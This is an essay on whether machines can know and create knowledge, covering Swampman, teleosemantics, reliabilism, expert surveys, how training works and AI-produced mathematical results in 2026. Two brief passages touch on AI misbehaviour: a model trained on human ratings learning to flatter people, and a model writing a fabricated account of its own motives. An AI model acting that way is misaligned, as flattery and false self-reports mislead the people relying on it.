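In a digital version of Swampman, a trained neural network is stored as a file of 10 billion 16-bit numbers, and a random number generator happens to produce an identical file. The odds against this are a number with about 48 billion digits, but it is possible. Both files would give the same answers on the same chip. On Millikan's theory, though, the accidental file would mean nothing even if the trained one did. A copy of the trained file would differ from the accidental one because its contents would come from the original's history. So her theory doesn't favour neurons over silicon, but it implies that running the right program isn't enough for knowledge.

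Teleosemantics allows machines to have meaningful states if training counts as the right kind of history. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), it requires only a suitable history of selection. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes a broader theory by the philosopher Nicholas Shea, in which a function can come from natural selection, from helping an individual system persist, or from learning by feedback. On Shea's theory, even Swampman would begin to acquire functions as he learned.

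*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* calls training a form of artificial selection, but notes that mutations are random, while training adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors. This difference shouldn't matter to Millikan, because her argument depends on why a state was kept, not how it first arose. If a plant breeder could produce useful mutations on demand, the resulting thorns would still be for protecting the plant.

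A more serious problem is that language models begin by learning to predict missing words. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) says that teleosemantics requires functions directed at things in the world, and that such functions are hard to find at this stage of training. A state that helps a model write "Paris" after "the capital of France is" might function only to predict the word and have nothing to do with the city.

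But a state can serve one function by performing another, as the toad's state serves reproduction by tracking flies. A network that learns to predict the moves in written records of a board game may likewise do so by tracking the board, because the players' moves depended on it. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also considers whether later training, in which people rate a model's answers, could give its states functions that involve the world. This works only if the ratings depend on whether the answers are true. A model that earned good ratings by flattering people would have states whose function is to flatter. The case is clearer for a system rewarded when a bridge design holds or a robot reaches the door, because the world itself then determines which states training keeps.

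### Reliable, or working as designed?

Reliabilism, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, does not require a history of this kind. According to its early form, a belief is justified if the process that produced it tends to produce true beliefs. Swampman's eyes are as good as Davidson's, so if he has beliefs at all, he can soon know that it is raining. A machine can know it too, if it has beliefs and its sensors are reliable.

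The theory is hard to apply because every process belongs to many types, which can differ in reliability. Suppose a language model answers 890 of 900 questions about capital cities correctly, but only 10 of 100 about Victorian railway timetables. Each correct timetable answer could be classed as the product of answering questions in general, which is 90 per cent reliable, or of answering timetable questions, which is 10 per cent reliable. The same problem arises for human eyesight, which is better at noon than at dusk.

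Plantinga (1993), in *Why We Need Proper Function*, argues that reliability isn't enough anyway. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* describes his best-known case, a man whose brain lesion gives him mostly false beliefs, but also the belief that he has a brain lesion. The process behind that last belief is always right, yet the man doesn't seem to know that he has a lesion. Plantinga calls whatever turns true belief into knowledge "warrant", and his first version of the theory says that a belief has it only if:

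1. properly working faculties produce the belief;
2. those faculties aim at true beliefs;
3. their design is good enough to make true beliefs likely in the right environment;
4. the thinker is in the kind of environment that the design suits.

Plantinga believes that God designed human faculties, but others who hold this kind of view attribute the design to natural selection. A machine could meet the first condition more literally than a person, since its engineers can say what it is supposed to do. The second condition is harder to meet, because a model that has learned only to continue text is working properly when it continues a flat-earth pamphlet with more falsehoods. Its makers would also have to train it to aim at the truth.

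Plantinga's theory allows for unusual ways of knowing. Feldman, one of his critics, described twins who apparently saw at a glance that 111 matches had fallen on the floor, and suggested that they knew this because their brains departed from the normal design. Plantinga answered that they might have a slightly different design, as Mozart might have. By the same reasoning, an artificial mind could know things by a process that would be a malfunction in a person.

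Swampman is a difficult case for Plantinga because nobody designed him and he has no evolutionary history. Plantinga doubts that a thinker could arise by chance. If one could, he says, a design could too, since Swampman could surely get drunk, and his faculties would then be working badly. This reply weakens Plantinga's position considerably, because if a design can arise by chance, it's unclear what requiring a design adds to requiring reliability.

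According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boyce and Moon's *In Defense of Proper Functionalism* traces people's sympathy for Swampman to the principle that if one thinker's belief has warrant, and another thinker comes to hold the same belief in the same way and in a similar environment, the second belief has warrant too. The paper argues that this principle has counterexamples. The principle is very close to the idea that the same norms apply to all thinkers, whatever kind of thing they are. If it is false, a person and a machine could reach the same conclusion by the same steps from the same evidence, and yet only one of them might have knowledge.

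Ernest Sosa, who raised Swampman against Plantinga, explains knowledge by competence instead. A thinker knows something if it reaches the truth through skill, and knows it "full well" if it also competently judges that its skill is adequate. Anneborg (2020), in *Computing Machinery and Knowledge*, applies this to a self-driving car and concludes that it has the first kind of knowledge but lacks the conscious reflection that the second requires. But *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* points out that programmers in the 1980s had already built systems that tracked and examined their own reasoning. A car that does not drive in fog because it has recorded too many errors there is judging its own skill, whether or not it is conscious.

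| View | Does Swampman know anything on his first day? | Could a machine know anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit skill | Yes, he can already ride a bicycle | Yes, if it can learn skills |
| Enactivism | Yes, he is alive | Only if it maintains itself |
| Millikan | No | Yes, if training gives its states functions |
| Plantinga | No, unless a design can arise by chance | Yes, if its design aims at truth |
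| Reliabilism | Yes, if he has beliefs | Yes, if it has beliefs and is reliable |

Swampman is a better candidate for knowledge than a trained language model under enactivism, but the model may be the better candidate under Millikan's theory. People have both living bodies and a history of selection, so ordinary human cases can't show which of the two matters, if either does.

### What philosophers and computer scientists think

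In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues asked 105 people what knowledge is and whether language models can have it. About half were philosophers and 36 per cent were computer scientists. They were volunteers from mailing lists, research groups and the researchers' own contacts, so they may not represent either profession.

| Question | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
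| Can non-human entities know? | 22% no | 7% no |
| Should knowledge have a different definition for humans and non-humans? | 33% different, 30% the same | 44% different, 34% the same |
| Do language models have knowledge now? | 11% yes, 54% no | 34% yes, 31% no |
| Can language models have knowledge in theory? | 24% yes, 33% no | 55% yes, 21% no |

The percentages leave out people who were undecided or gave another answer. With roughly 53 respondents, the gap between 33 and 30 per cent is one or two people, so the philosophers were nearly evenly split over the definition. The first question was deliberately vague, so someone thinking of dogs could answer yes without accepting that a machine could know anything. The third question was about the models of 2024, which were far weaker than today's.

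Part of the disagreement was about the word "knowledge". Most people in both groups liked a definition, close to Sosa's, on which knowledge comes from intellectual virtue. But 52 per cent of the computer scientists were willing to count true belief as knowledge, while 49 per cent of the philosophers rejected this.

Fierro and colleagues showed how much the choice of definition matters by asking a small language model, Llama 3, about platypuses. It answered that platypuses are mammals, that they lay eggs and that mammals don't lay eggs. Under a strict definition that rules out contradictory beliefs, the model didn't know that platypuses are mammals. It did know under a definition that requires a true belief with a justification, because it could explain step by step why they count as mammals. Many people would give the same three answers, and few philosophers would conclude that they don't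 know what a platypus is.

A respondent who wants two definitions of knowledge could also think that the same rules apply to everyone. They might reserve the strict sense of "knowledge" for creatures with beliefs, use a looser sense for machines, and still hold that both should give up a theory when the evidence contradicts it.

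## Do today's AI systems create knowledge in the way people do?

People who disagree about whether machines have knowledge can still agree on how machines get their answers, and compare that process with guessing and looking for errors. Today's leading systems are neural networks that engineers train in stages and then apply to problems. New ideas and corrections enter differently at each stage, so the comparison with people depends on the stage.

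### Adjusting numbers to reduce an error

What a network does depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of it affects the others. The largest networks have many billions of them. Training starts from random weights and repeats a rule called gradient descent:

w ← w − η∇L

Here w is the network's weights, and the loss L measures how wrong its outputs are. The gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as each weight increases, so subtracting it moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss. The small number η sets the size of the step.

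The spring that stretched by 2, 4 and 7 centimetres under loads of 1, 2 and 3 kilograms needs only one such number, the slope of the line. Its loss is

L = (w − 2)² + (2w − 4)² + (3w − 7)²

and the gradient works out as 28w − 62. At a slope of 3, the gradient is 22. If η is 0.02, the next slope is 3 − 0.44 = 2.56, then come 2.37 and 2.28, and the sequence approaches the best slope, about 2.21.

In the first stage of training a language model, the loss measures how badly the model predicted the next word of a text, usually one that a person wrote. If the model gave the actual word a probability of 1/4, the loss is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. Raising the probability to 1/2 cuts the loss to 1 bit.

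Popper's objection to induction also applies to gradient descent, which looks like induction because a network is trained only on examples and ends up with general patterns. The examples don't fully determine those patterns, which also depend on the network's architecture, its starting weights and how engineers train it. Two networks with different starting weights can fit the same text equally well and still make different predictions about a new sentence.

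Nielson and Elton view each setting of the weights as a guess. This fits the spring example well enough, but these guesses only slightly resemble a scientist's conjectures. The training procedure never compares rival ideas, and it has no way to test whether the loss was the right thing to reduce. If it had been used to fit the exponent in Newton's law of gravity, it might have found 2.00000016, but it could not have replaced the law with curved space.

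"Guided error correction" is probably the best description of how a network is trained, but training may not be the right thing to compare with a person's thinking. When people learn, the connections between their neurons change, and nobody calls each change a conjecture. A scientist's guesses have more in common with what a trained network writes when given a problem.

### Rewarding answers that pass a check

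Engineers then train the model by reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a checker scores each one by comparing it with a known answer, running the code it contains or verifying a proof. A common form of the update is

w ← w + η × sum of (score − average score) × ∇ log p(attempt)

where p(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to writing that attempt. Attempts that score above average become more likely and the others less likely.

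If two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, while the rest score 0, the average is 0.25. Each attempt counts by its difference from that average, which is +0.75 for a correct attempt and −0.25 for a wrong one. If all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model can therefore learn from a hard problem in this way only if it already solves it sometimes.

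This is much closer to variation and selection. The model picks each word partly at random, so its attempts differ, and the checker eliminates the bad ones regardless of how they arose. But each round starts from whatever worked before, so the search isn't blind.

Search systems apply the same idea without changing the model's weights. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch had a language model write variants of a short program. FunSearch ran and scored each variant, then gave the best ones back to the model as examples to improve on. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid, with three positions in each direction, so that no three lie on a line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, beating the previous record of 496. Its 2025 successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite much longer programs. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with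 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 requires.

The strongest models of 2026 often don't need this machinery, because they propose and reject ideas within a single long piece of written reasoning.

| Process | Where new candidates come from | Where criticism comes from | Who chooses the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | Calculated changes to the weights | Comparison with the actual next word | Engineers |
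| Reinforcement learning | The model's partly random attempts | A checker that engineers provide | Engineers |
| Program search | A model that rewrites earlier programs | A scoring test | Whoever writes the test |
| Extended reasoning | Ideas the model writes down in turn | The model's own checks, then outside ones | Whoever writes the prompt |

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by shrinking the grid. In an ordinary grid, a point away from the edge has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, because 5² equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². If the spacing shrinks to a fifth of a unit, those 12 points are one unit away, and a large grid has about 6n pairs. Bigger grids allow distances with more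 of these coincidences, which raises the number of pairs to about

n^(1 + C/log log n)

for some constant C. The fraction in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

A model at OpenAI (2026) disproved this in May. It proved that for infinitely many values of n there are arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. For 10¹⁰⁰ points, n^0.014 is only about 25, but it grows without limit as n increases.

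The points of a square grid correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model instead used richer number systems, which it made more complex as the number of points grew. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, by Alon, Bloom and colleagues, contains a shorter version of the proof and comments from nine mathematicians. One of them, Sawin, explains why experts were likely to miss the idea. Anyone who picks one richer system and then enlarges the grid, as Erdős did, gets exactly Erdős's result again, so there is no sign that the choice of system matters. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited complexity. He had thought of letting the complexity grow, but such constructions are hard to keep track of and often fail.

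The model's chain of thought, the text it produced while working, looks much like conjecture and criticism. Arul Shankar reports that most of it consists of attempts to build a counterexample, although nearly all experts believed the conjecture was true. It covers many ideas quickly and then develops the successful one methodically. It includes the suggestion that the enormous complexity of some constructions might be "a source of possible counterexamples". The text may be an incomplete record because, as Timothy Gowers points out, a lot more thinking could lie behind each written step.

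People contributed the question and most of the number theory that the proof relies on. According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, OpenAI's researchers gave the model the conjecture and left it to work on its own. The model generated the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used another OpenAI system to improve the presentation. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and simplified it. Sawin, for instance, saw that a single prime number was enough where the model had used many.

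Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, believes the same group of experts could have found the counterexample in a similar amount of time. But nobody had any particular reason to assemble them without the model's proof. She also warns that one success doesn't show how often AI's proposed proofs have been wrong.

### Three points with the same destination

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume near each point. Where it isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different places. The Jacobian conjecture, posed in 1939, is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. The map would then never send two different points to the same place, however far apart they are.

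Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* takes its title from the post on X in which Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample in July 2026. With u standing for 1 + xy, the map takes (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

- u³z + y²u(1 + 3u)
- y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(1 + 3u)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for example, the last formula gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

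*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the counterexample with a proof-checking program. The paper reports that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work that led to the counterexample.

Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, analyzed the example in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) and thought a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it. The determinant of such a map could have about 1,300 terms besides the constant, all of which must cancel, but each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. So Fable almost certainly didn't find the map by trying formulas at random, though it may well have tried and rejected more structured ideas.

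Tao also gives an explanation that makes the map look much less like a miracle. It starts with multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. Three different inputs give the product (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3), because any of the three factors could have been the linear one. But changing an input slightly moves its roots only slightly, so anyone who knew the original input could still tell which root belonged to the linear factor. The operation therefore gives different outputs for nearby inputs but the same output for some distant ones, as a counterexample requires. The rest of the construction reduces this operation to three dimensions, and Tao says he has no fully satisfying geometric explanation of why that works.

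Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, object that the AI did not explain its answer. They explain which terms appear in the formulas but leave the coefficients as an open problem. Their description makes Fable resemble Deutsch's imaginary oracle, which could predict but not explain. The comparison is not quite fair, because an unexplained answer may still come from work that used the underlying structure, and the odds against a random discovery suggest that this one did. Tao discussed the problem with an AI chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations.

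### The cheapest way to connect a network

Suppose a company wants to link four offices by cable, and the possible links cost 1 for AB, 2 for BC, 3 for AC, 4 for CD and 5 for BD. It can repeatedly add the cheapest remaining link that doesn't close a loop. That gives AB, BC and CD, at a total cost of 7, the least possible. The result is called a minimum spanning tree.

This method first has to sort the links by cost, and sorting takes more steps per link as the network grows. For decades, computer scientists wanted a method that made no random choices and never needed more than a fixed number of steps per link. The best earlier method came extremely close, because its number of steps per link grew too slowly to ever matter in practice.

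*A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) closed the gap in November. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". Khanna, Putterman and Song verified the work, then simplified and clarified it. Aaronson's wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had spent about two years on the same problem.

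| Discovery | Source of the question | What the AI contributed | What people did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős, then OpenAI's researchers | A complete proof | Checked, shortened and generalised it |
| Jacobian conjecture | An old conjecture, with a prompt from Mathew | The work that led to the map | Verified and explained it |
| Minimum spanning tree | A problem open for decades | The main ideas | Verified, simplified and clarified them |

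Sometimes an AI system proposes a stronger conjecture and people prove it. *A Low-Diameter Nash-Williams–Tutte Theorem* (2026) began with a proof that certain networks contain (1 − ε)k trees with two desirable properties. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate whether they could improve on this. After a long exploration, Astra suggested that all k trees were possible and proposed an approach. The researchers examined it and then developed a proof with a very different structure.

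### How new were the ideas?

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought it proved Erdős's conjecture and spent the evening adjusting his view of the world. He was relieved to learn that it disproved the conjecture, because he could imagine a machine finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

Gowers suggests measuring how hard a proof is to find by how many hints an expert would need. If the hints take k bits to write down and the expert then needs time t to finish, the difficulty could be roughly 2ᵏ + t. The first term is exponential because an expert without hints could try every possible sequence of k bits. For the unit distance problem, the first two hints would be to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. He guessed that Guth and Katz's proof of a related result would need many more hints. He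 also bet that AI would soon solve problems that couldn't be explained away as easier than expected.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI released 372 results in one day in October, including a proof of the unique games conjecture, on which Moshkovitz had worked for years. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that the permanent, a number calculated from a square table, takes far more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant, whose formula differs only in its plus and minus signs. These are proofs, so it's no longer reasonable to say that AI is good only at finding counterexamples.

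Whether AI invents new concepts is harder to settle. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck as saying that the model behind the unit distance proof hadn't invented anything fundamentally new. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, quotes OpenAI's Noam Brown as saying in August 2026 that Astra wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures, and that it had failed on other major problems. AI is quickly getting better at solving major problems, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis showed, but a model could solve every famous problem without founding a new field.

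The blogger Andy Masley thinks the claim that AI can't create knowledge is obviously false. He asked Claude how many avocado toasts from Washington restaurants would cost as much as renovating the city's main railway station. Claude answered about half a billion and gave sources. The answer appears to be true, and probably nobody had believed it before, so Masley had acquired a new justified true belief. He adds that a couple of Google searches could have done the same.

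This shows that "new knowledge" can mean very little. It doesn't answer Deutsch, because Masley was the one with the new belief and a price in toast doesn't explain anything. The mathematical discoveries are much better evidence, since a proof can show why a conjecture fails.

Masley suspects that the critics mean new concepts, and he partly agrees with them about those. He finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data hinted at them. A reader replied under his post that people didn't invent them all at once either, but developed the idea bit by bit over a long time. To compare models with people fairly, researchers could train a model only on texts from before some concept appeared, give it the problems that led people to that concept, and see whether it arrived at the concept or at something equally useful.

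### Seven gaps between human and machine judgement

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that language models only seem to judge as people do. It lists seven differences between human and model judgment and supports most of them with reports of errors.

| Gap | Evidence they give | Does it apply to a system that checks its work? |
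|---|---|---|
| Grounding in the senses and social life | Models miss sarcasm that a tone of voice would reveal | Yes, though a proof needs neither |
| Parsing a situation | Splitting words into pieces can hide a negation | Less, because a check can catch the error |
| Experience | Models fail tests of everyday physics and of what others believe | Yes, but it matters little in pure mathematics |
| Motivation | One model rejected harassing a woman to prevent nuclear war but accepted torturing her | Yes |
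| Causal reasoning | Models do much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causes | Less, if the system can run experiments |
| Knowing what one doesn't know | Models confidently state falsehoods | Less, because a check can reject an answer |
| Values and stakes | Mistakes cost the model nothing | Yes, though training can penalise mistakes |

The list rests on a general argument about how models generate text. A model repeatedly picks a likely next word, which Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare to a random walk through a network of words. They say that nothing in this process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one.

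This is a reasonable criticism of a model that has only learned to predict text, but reinforcement learning on checked answers is different. If a checker accepts only correct proofs, training makes a line of reasoning more likely because it led to a correct proof. This applies only to what the checker tests, so it might not improve the model's judgement of a news story.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also dismiss tools such as document search, which they say make a system "more convincing rather than more knowing". That may be true of a tool that only supplies more text, but a proof checker can reject what the model writes, however convincing it sounds. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come close to granting this when they say that external mechanisms can further constrain a model's output.

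They add that the condition they describe persists even when a system is accurate. If so, the errors they list are weak evidence for it, since they would diagnose the same condition in a model that made no errors. They would have to rely on their argument about how models work, which is least convincing for systems whose training and output both go through strict checks.

### Who chooses the problem?

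For Deutsch, the most important difference between today's AI systems and people is motivation. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports a 2025 exchange between him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Altman proposed a test in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with general relativity, and explains why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing evidence of general intelligence. He thinks people recognise one another as intelligent by their stories, because thinking is mainly about choosing motivations rather than turning prompts into outputs.

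No machine could pass the first part of this test by computation alone. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), by a theoretical physicist who has helped to train AI models, points out that a computer, like a theorist with a pencil, can propose a theory about nature, but somebody has to test it against observations to settle the question. But a computer can check a whole mathematical proof without any observations, which is one reason the clearest AI discoveries so far are in mathematics.

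The second part of the test is easier to fake. A model that has read thousands of scientists' memoirs could write a moving account of why it chose quantum gravity, even if a user had assigned it the problem. Deutsch says outputs alone can't prove intelligence, and such an account is an output. People also give mistaken accounts of their own motives. But a company can keep a complete record of what it asked a model to do, so outsiders could check a model's account better than a person's.

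OpenAI's model produced the unit distance proof while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős problems. Daniel Litt, writing in the same volume as Gowers, writes that the best independent work by AI had come from going through entire lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas human mathematicians follow their curiosity to a few questions and try to understand them deeply.

This is a real difference, but it doesn't show that the model created no knowledge. A doctoral student whose supervisor assigns the problem still creates knowledge by solving it. Deutsch could reply that the student chooses many smaller problems along the way, but the model did too. It worked mostly on disproving a conjecture that nearly everyone believed, and then decided which number systems to pursue. Even if choosing one's own problems is essential to being a person, as Deutsch thinks, it may not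 be essential to finding an explanation.

### Three readings of the evidence

The evidence allows three readings, and they have different consequences for the thesis that all thinkers create knowledge in the same way.

| Reading | Consequence for the thesis | Best evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines create explanatory knowledge by the same process as people | Supports it | The unit distance model tried many ideas and dropped most of them |
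| Machines create it by a different process | Refutes it | Training by gradient descent is unlike a scientist's reasoning |
| Machines don't create it | Leaves it untested | People explained the Jacobian counterexample afterwards |

On the third reading, today's AI systems are no more of a counterexample than a chess program is, but this is hard to maintain for the unit distance proof. Shankar called it a very human proof. Thomas Bloom asked himself whether it had taught mathematicians something new about the problem, and his answer was a qualified yes. If Tsimerman had found the same proof, nobody would doubt that he had created explanatory knowledge.

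The choice between the other two readings depends on how closely one looks. In outline, the model and a mathematician both propose ideas, look for faults and keep what survives. But they differ a lot in detail. A language model usually works with fixed weights, so solving a problem teaches it nothing lasting unless engineers train it again. A mathematician learns from the solution and goes on to the next problem, which is the last step in Popper's account of how knowledge grows. Here people took that step. Sawin asked whether the new method would also work in three dimensions, or for the related problem of how few different distances n points can have. He found serious obstacles to both.

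None of this refutes the thesis if "the same way" means only guessing and correcting errors. But Deutsch then has to accept that language models, which he considers the wrong path to AGI, already create explanations in the way he says every thinker must. If he also requires thinkers to choose their own problems, then the unit distance proof came about in some other way, and he has to either deny that it is explanatory knowledge or give up the thesis.

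## Could an artificial mind understand what no human could?

If machines can create explanations, they might create some that no person could follow. A dog can live with people all its life without understanding what money is, and people may be just as unable to understand some truths.

In 1989 the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never lead it to understand that theory. His main example was the link between the brain and consciousness. People can observe their experiences only through introspection, and neurons only by examining brains. McGinn argued that people form new concepts by extending the ones they get from these two sources, and that no such extension would produce a concept of the brain property that explains consciousness. He thought this property was natural, so a mind with a different design might understand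 it easily.

The astronomer Martin Rees has a similar view about physics. As Deutsch described it to Patel, Rees thinks extraterrestrials may understand something beyond quantum mechanics that people can't, just as people understand quantum mechanics and apes can't. On this view, adding hardware to the brain wouldn't help people understand it.

Deutsch disagrees with both. He calls people universal explainers, meaning that with enough memory and time they can create an explanation of anything that can be explained. He thinks an AGI would be one too, so people and AGIs could in principle understand the same things.

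### What more memory can't fix

Suppose a program predicts the tide by fitting polynomials, which are formulas like 3 + 2t − t², to past measurements. With more memory it can use longer formulas and match longer records. But every polynomial that isn't constant eventually rises or falls without limit, so none of the program's formulas can describe a tide that rises and falls forever. Although the program runs on a universal computer, it would need a new kind of formula to describe that pattern, and a faster computer wouldn't provide one.

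The fact that brains and computers differ only in speed and memory therefore doesn't rule out cognitive closure. Deutsch recognises this, and told Patel that his argument has two parts, one about hardware and one about software.

The software half depends on what makes an explanation good. Patel asked what could show that some interesting problems are insoluble. Deutsch admitted that no experiment could settle this, but said that any such claim is a bad explanation because one could say the same about anything. Someone could claim, for instance, that a robot reciting prepared sentences had replaced Patel a minute earlier. Logicians know that some mathematical questions are undecidable, but they have an argument that explains why. Even if the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still call it f(x) and study its properties.

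This is a good answer to someone who merely asserts that people have limits, as Rees seems to, but McGinn offers an explanation of why people can't solve his problem. His explanation is weak because it assumes that new concepts have to grow out of what people observe or feel. People have a concept of curved space, though nobody has ever seen or felt it. If people can guess at concepts, as Popper held, they aren't limited to extending what they perceive.

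In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch goes further and argues that if another mind could understand things that people couldn't, the world would be inexplicable, and that believing this amounts to believing in the supernatural. That doesn't follow, because the tide has a natural explanation that the polynomial program can't express.

The best evidence for Deutsch's view is that people have often invented concepts that weren't just longer versions of older ones, which the program can't do. Negative numbers, curved space and natural selection are examples. But the history of science would look much the same if there were concepts no human could form, because nobody would have recorded the failure to form them.

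### Does creativity come in degrees?

Deutsch blamed software for the difficulty some adults have in totaling a deposit slip. Patel asked why, in that case, identical twins who grow up in different families have such similar IQ scores. He put the correlation at 0.8, about the same as between one person's scores on two different days. Deutsch replied that the twins might share some unnoticed trait that affects how their adoptive parents treat them, perhaps when the twins are between three and a half and four and a half, without the parents being aware of it.

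By Deutsch's standard this is a poor explanation, because it would fit just as well if he changed the trait, the treatment and the ages. But the twins don't show that anyone has a fixed limit. Height is also strongly heritable, yet the average height of South Korean women rose by about 20 centimetres within a century, too quickly for their genes to have changed much.

The twin studies may only show that people learn at different speeds. Someone who learned 20 times more slowly than a typical student would need 80 years for a four-year degree. Deutsch could say that she can still understand anything other people can, and he might be right, but that would be of little practical use to her.

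Patel's other example was a cat that opens a door by climbing onto a counter and jumping on the handle, though it has never seen another cat do this. It seems to have guessed that pulling the handle down would work, then tested the guess. If that is a limited form of creativity, people might have a limited form too.

Deutsch answered that the knowledge is in the cat's genes. A wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest meets a pattern of trees that no wolf has seen before, and its inborn program is sophisticated enough to cope. He said the program isn't creative, because it would make the next wolf do the same thing in the same circumstances. Animals can't tell each other a story about a wolf that nearly ate them. Deutsch thinks telling a story is the same kind of activity as forming an explanation.

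The story is a much better test of creativity than the repetition. If Einstein's brain is a physical system that a computer can emulate, two exact emulations given the same inputs and the same random numbers will both discover general relativity, but nobody would conclude from this repetition that Einstein wasn't creative.

If the cat really does guess and test, as it seems to, then a mind can use conjecture and criticism in the broad sense and still never understand quantum mechanics, so minds with the same general method can differ in reach. Deutsch's argument therefore depends on a threshold above which a creative mind can explain anything. Computers provide a model for one. A calculator that can only work through a fixed list of sums becomes able to run any program once it has enough memory and an instruction to repeat steps until some condition holds. No further instruction will let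 it compute anything new. There may be a similar threshold for explanation, with cats below it and people above it. But nobody has written a program for human creativity, so nobody can show that people have passed the last threshold.

### Is the augmented thinker still the same one?

Suppose a theory makes sense only to someone who can hold 10,000 relations in mind at once. People can hold about six items. They could write the 10,000 relations in a notebook and confirm each one, but they would never grasp them all at once. Deutsch proposes augmenting the brain until it can hold them all.

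But this remedy would also work for apes. Deutsch thinks surgery could turn an ape into a person, although he told Patel that this would be highly immoral because the person would have a deficient brain. If a creature's reach includes whatever it could understand after surgery, then quantum mechanics is within an ape's reach. That would defeat Rees's comparison, but it would also defeat Deutsch's distinction between people and apes.

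Deutsch can reply that the ape needs a new program, whereas a person needs only more memory. That difference is clear when the added memory is a notebook or a larger store of facts. It's much less clear for working memory, because a mind that could consider 10,000 things at once might have to reorganise the way it thinks to use the extra room, and that could amount to a new program.

A better way to distinguish the cases is by how the change happens. A woman might add one item of working memory a month, learn to use it, and decide each time whether to continue. After many years, she would have as good a claim to be the same person as an adult has to be the child who once couldn't do fractions. The ape would wake up with a mind it hadn't helped to form. So augmentation can preserve the thinker if it's gradual and the thinker directs it.

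But this supports a weaker conclusion than Deutsch wants. It implies that, for anything that can be explained, a person could become someone able to understand it, but not that people as they are now could understand whatever a machine understands.

### Following the steps and seeing why

People can partly overcome the limits of working memory by treating many things as one. In 1973 the psychologists Chase and Simon showed players a chess position with about 25 pieces for five seconds. A master could put about 16 of them back in the right places and a beginner about four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the beginner. The master had been remembering familiar groups of pieces, such as a defensive formation, as single items.

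Mathematicians do the same with proofs. They prove a lemma, a smaller result on the way to the main one, and then use it without thinking about its proof. If a person can hold six ideas at once and group every six into a larger one, then ten levels of grouping cover

6¹⁰ ≈ 60 million

steps. Even a very long proof could therefore be within human reach, provided that each group has a short summary that does the work of its parts.

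Grouping can help a reader see why a result is true, as well as save space. The sum of the first n odd numbers is n²: 1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9, and so on. One proof adds the next odd number, 2n + 1, to n² to get n² + 2n + 1, which equals (n + 1)². Each step is easy to check, but a reader may finish it without seeing why odd numbers make squares. Another proof starts with a single dot and repeatedly adds an L-shaped border along two sides, making a square that is one dot wider and taller each time. Each border has two more dots than the last, so the borders contain 3, 5, 7 and so on.

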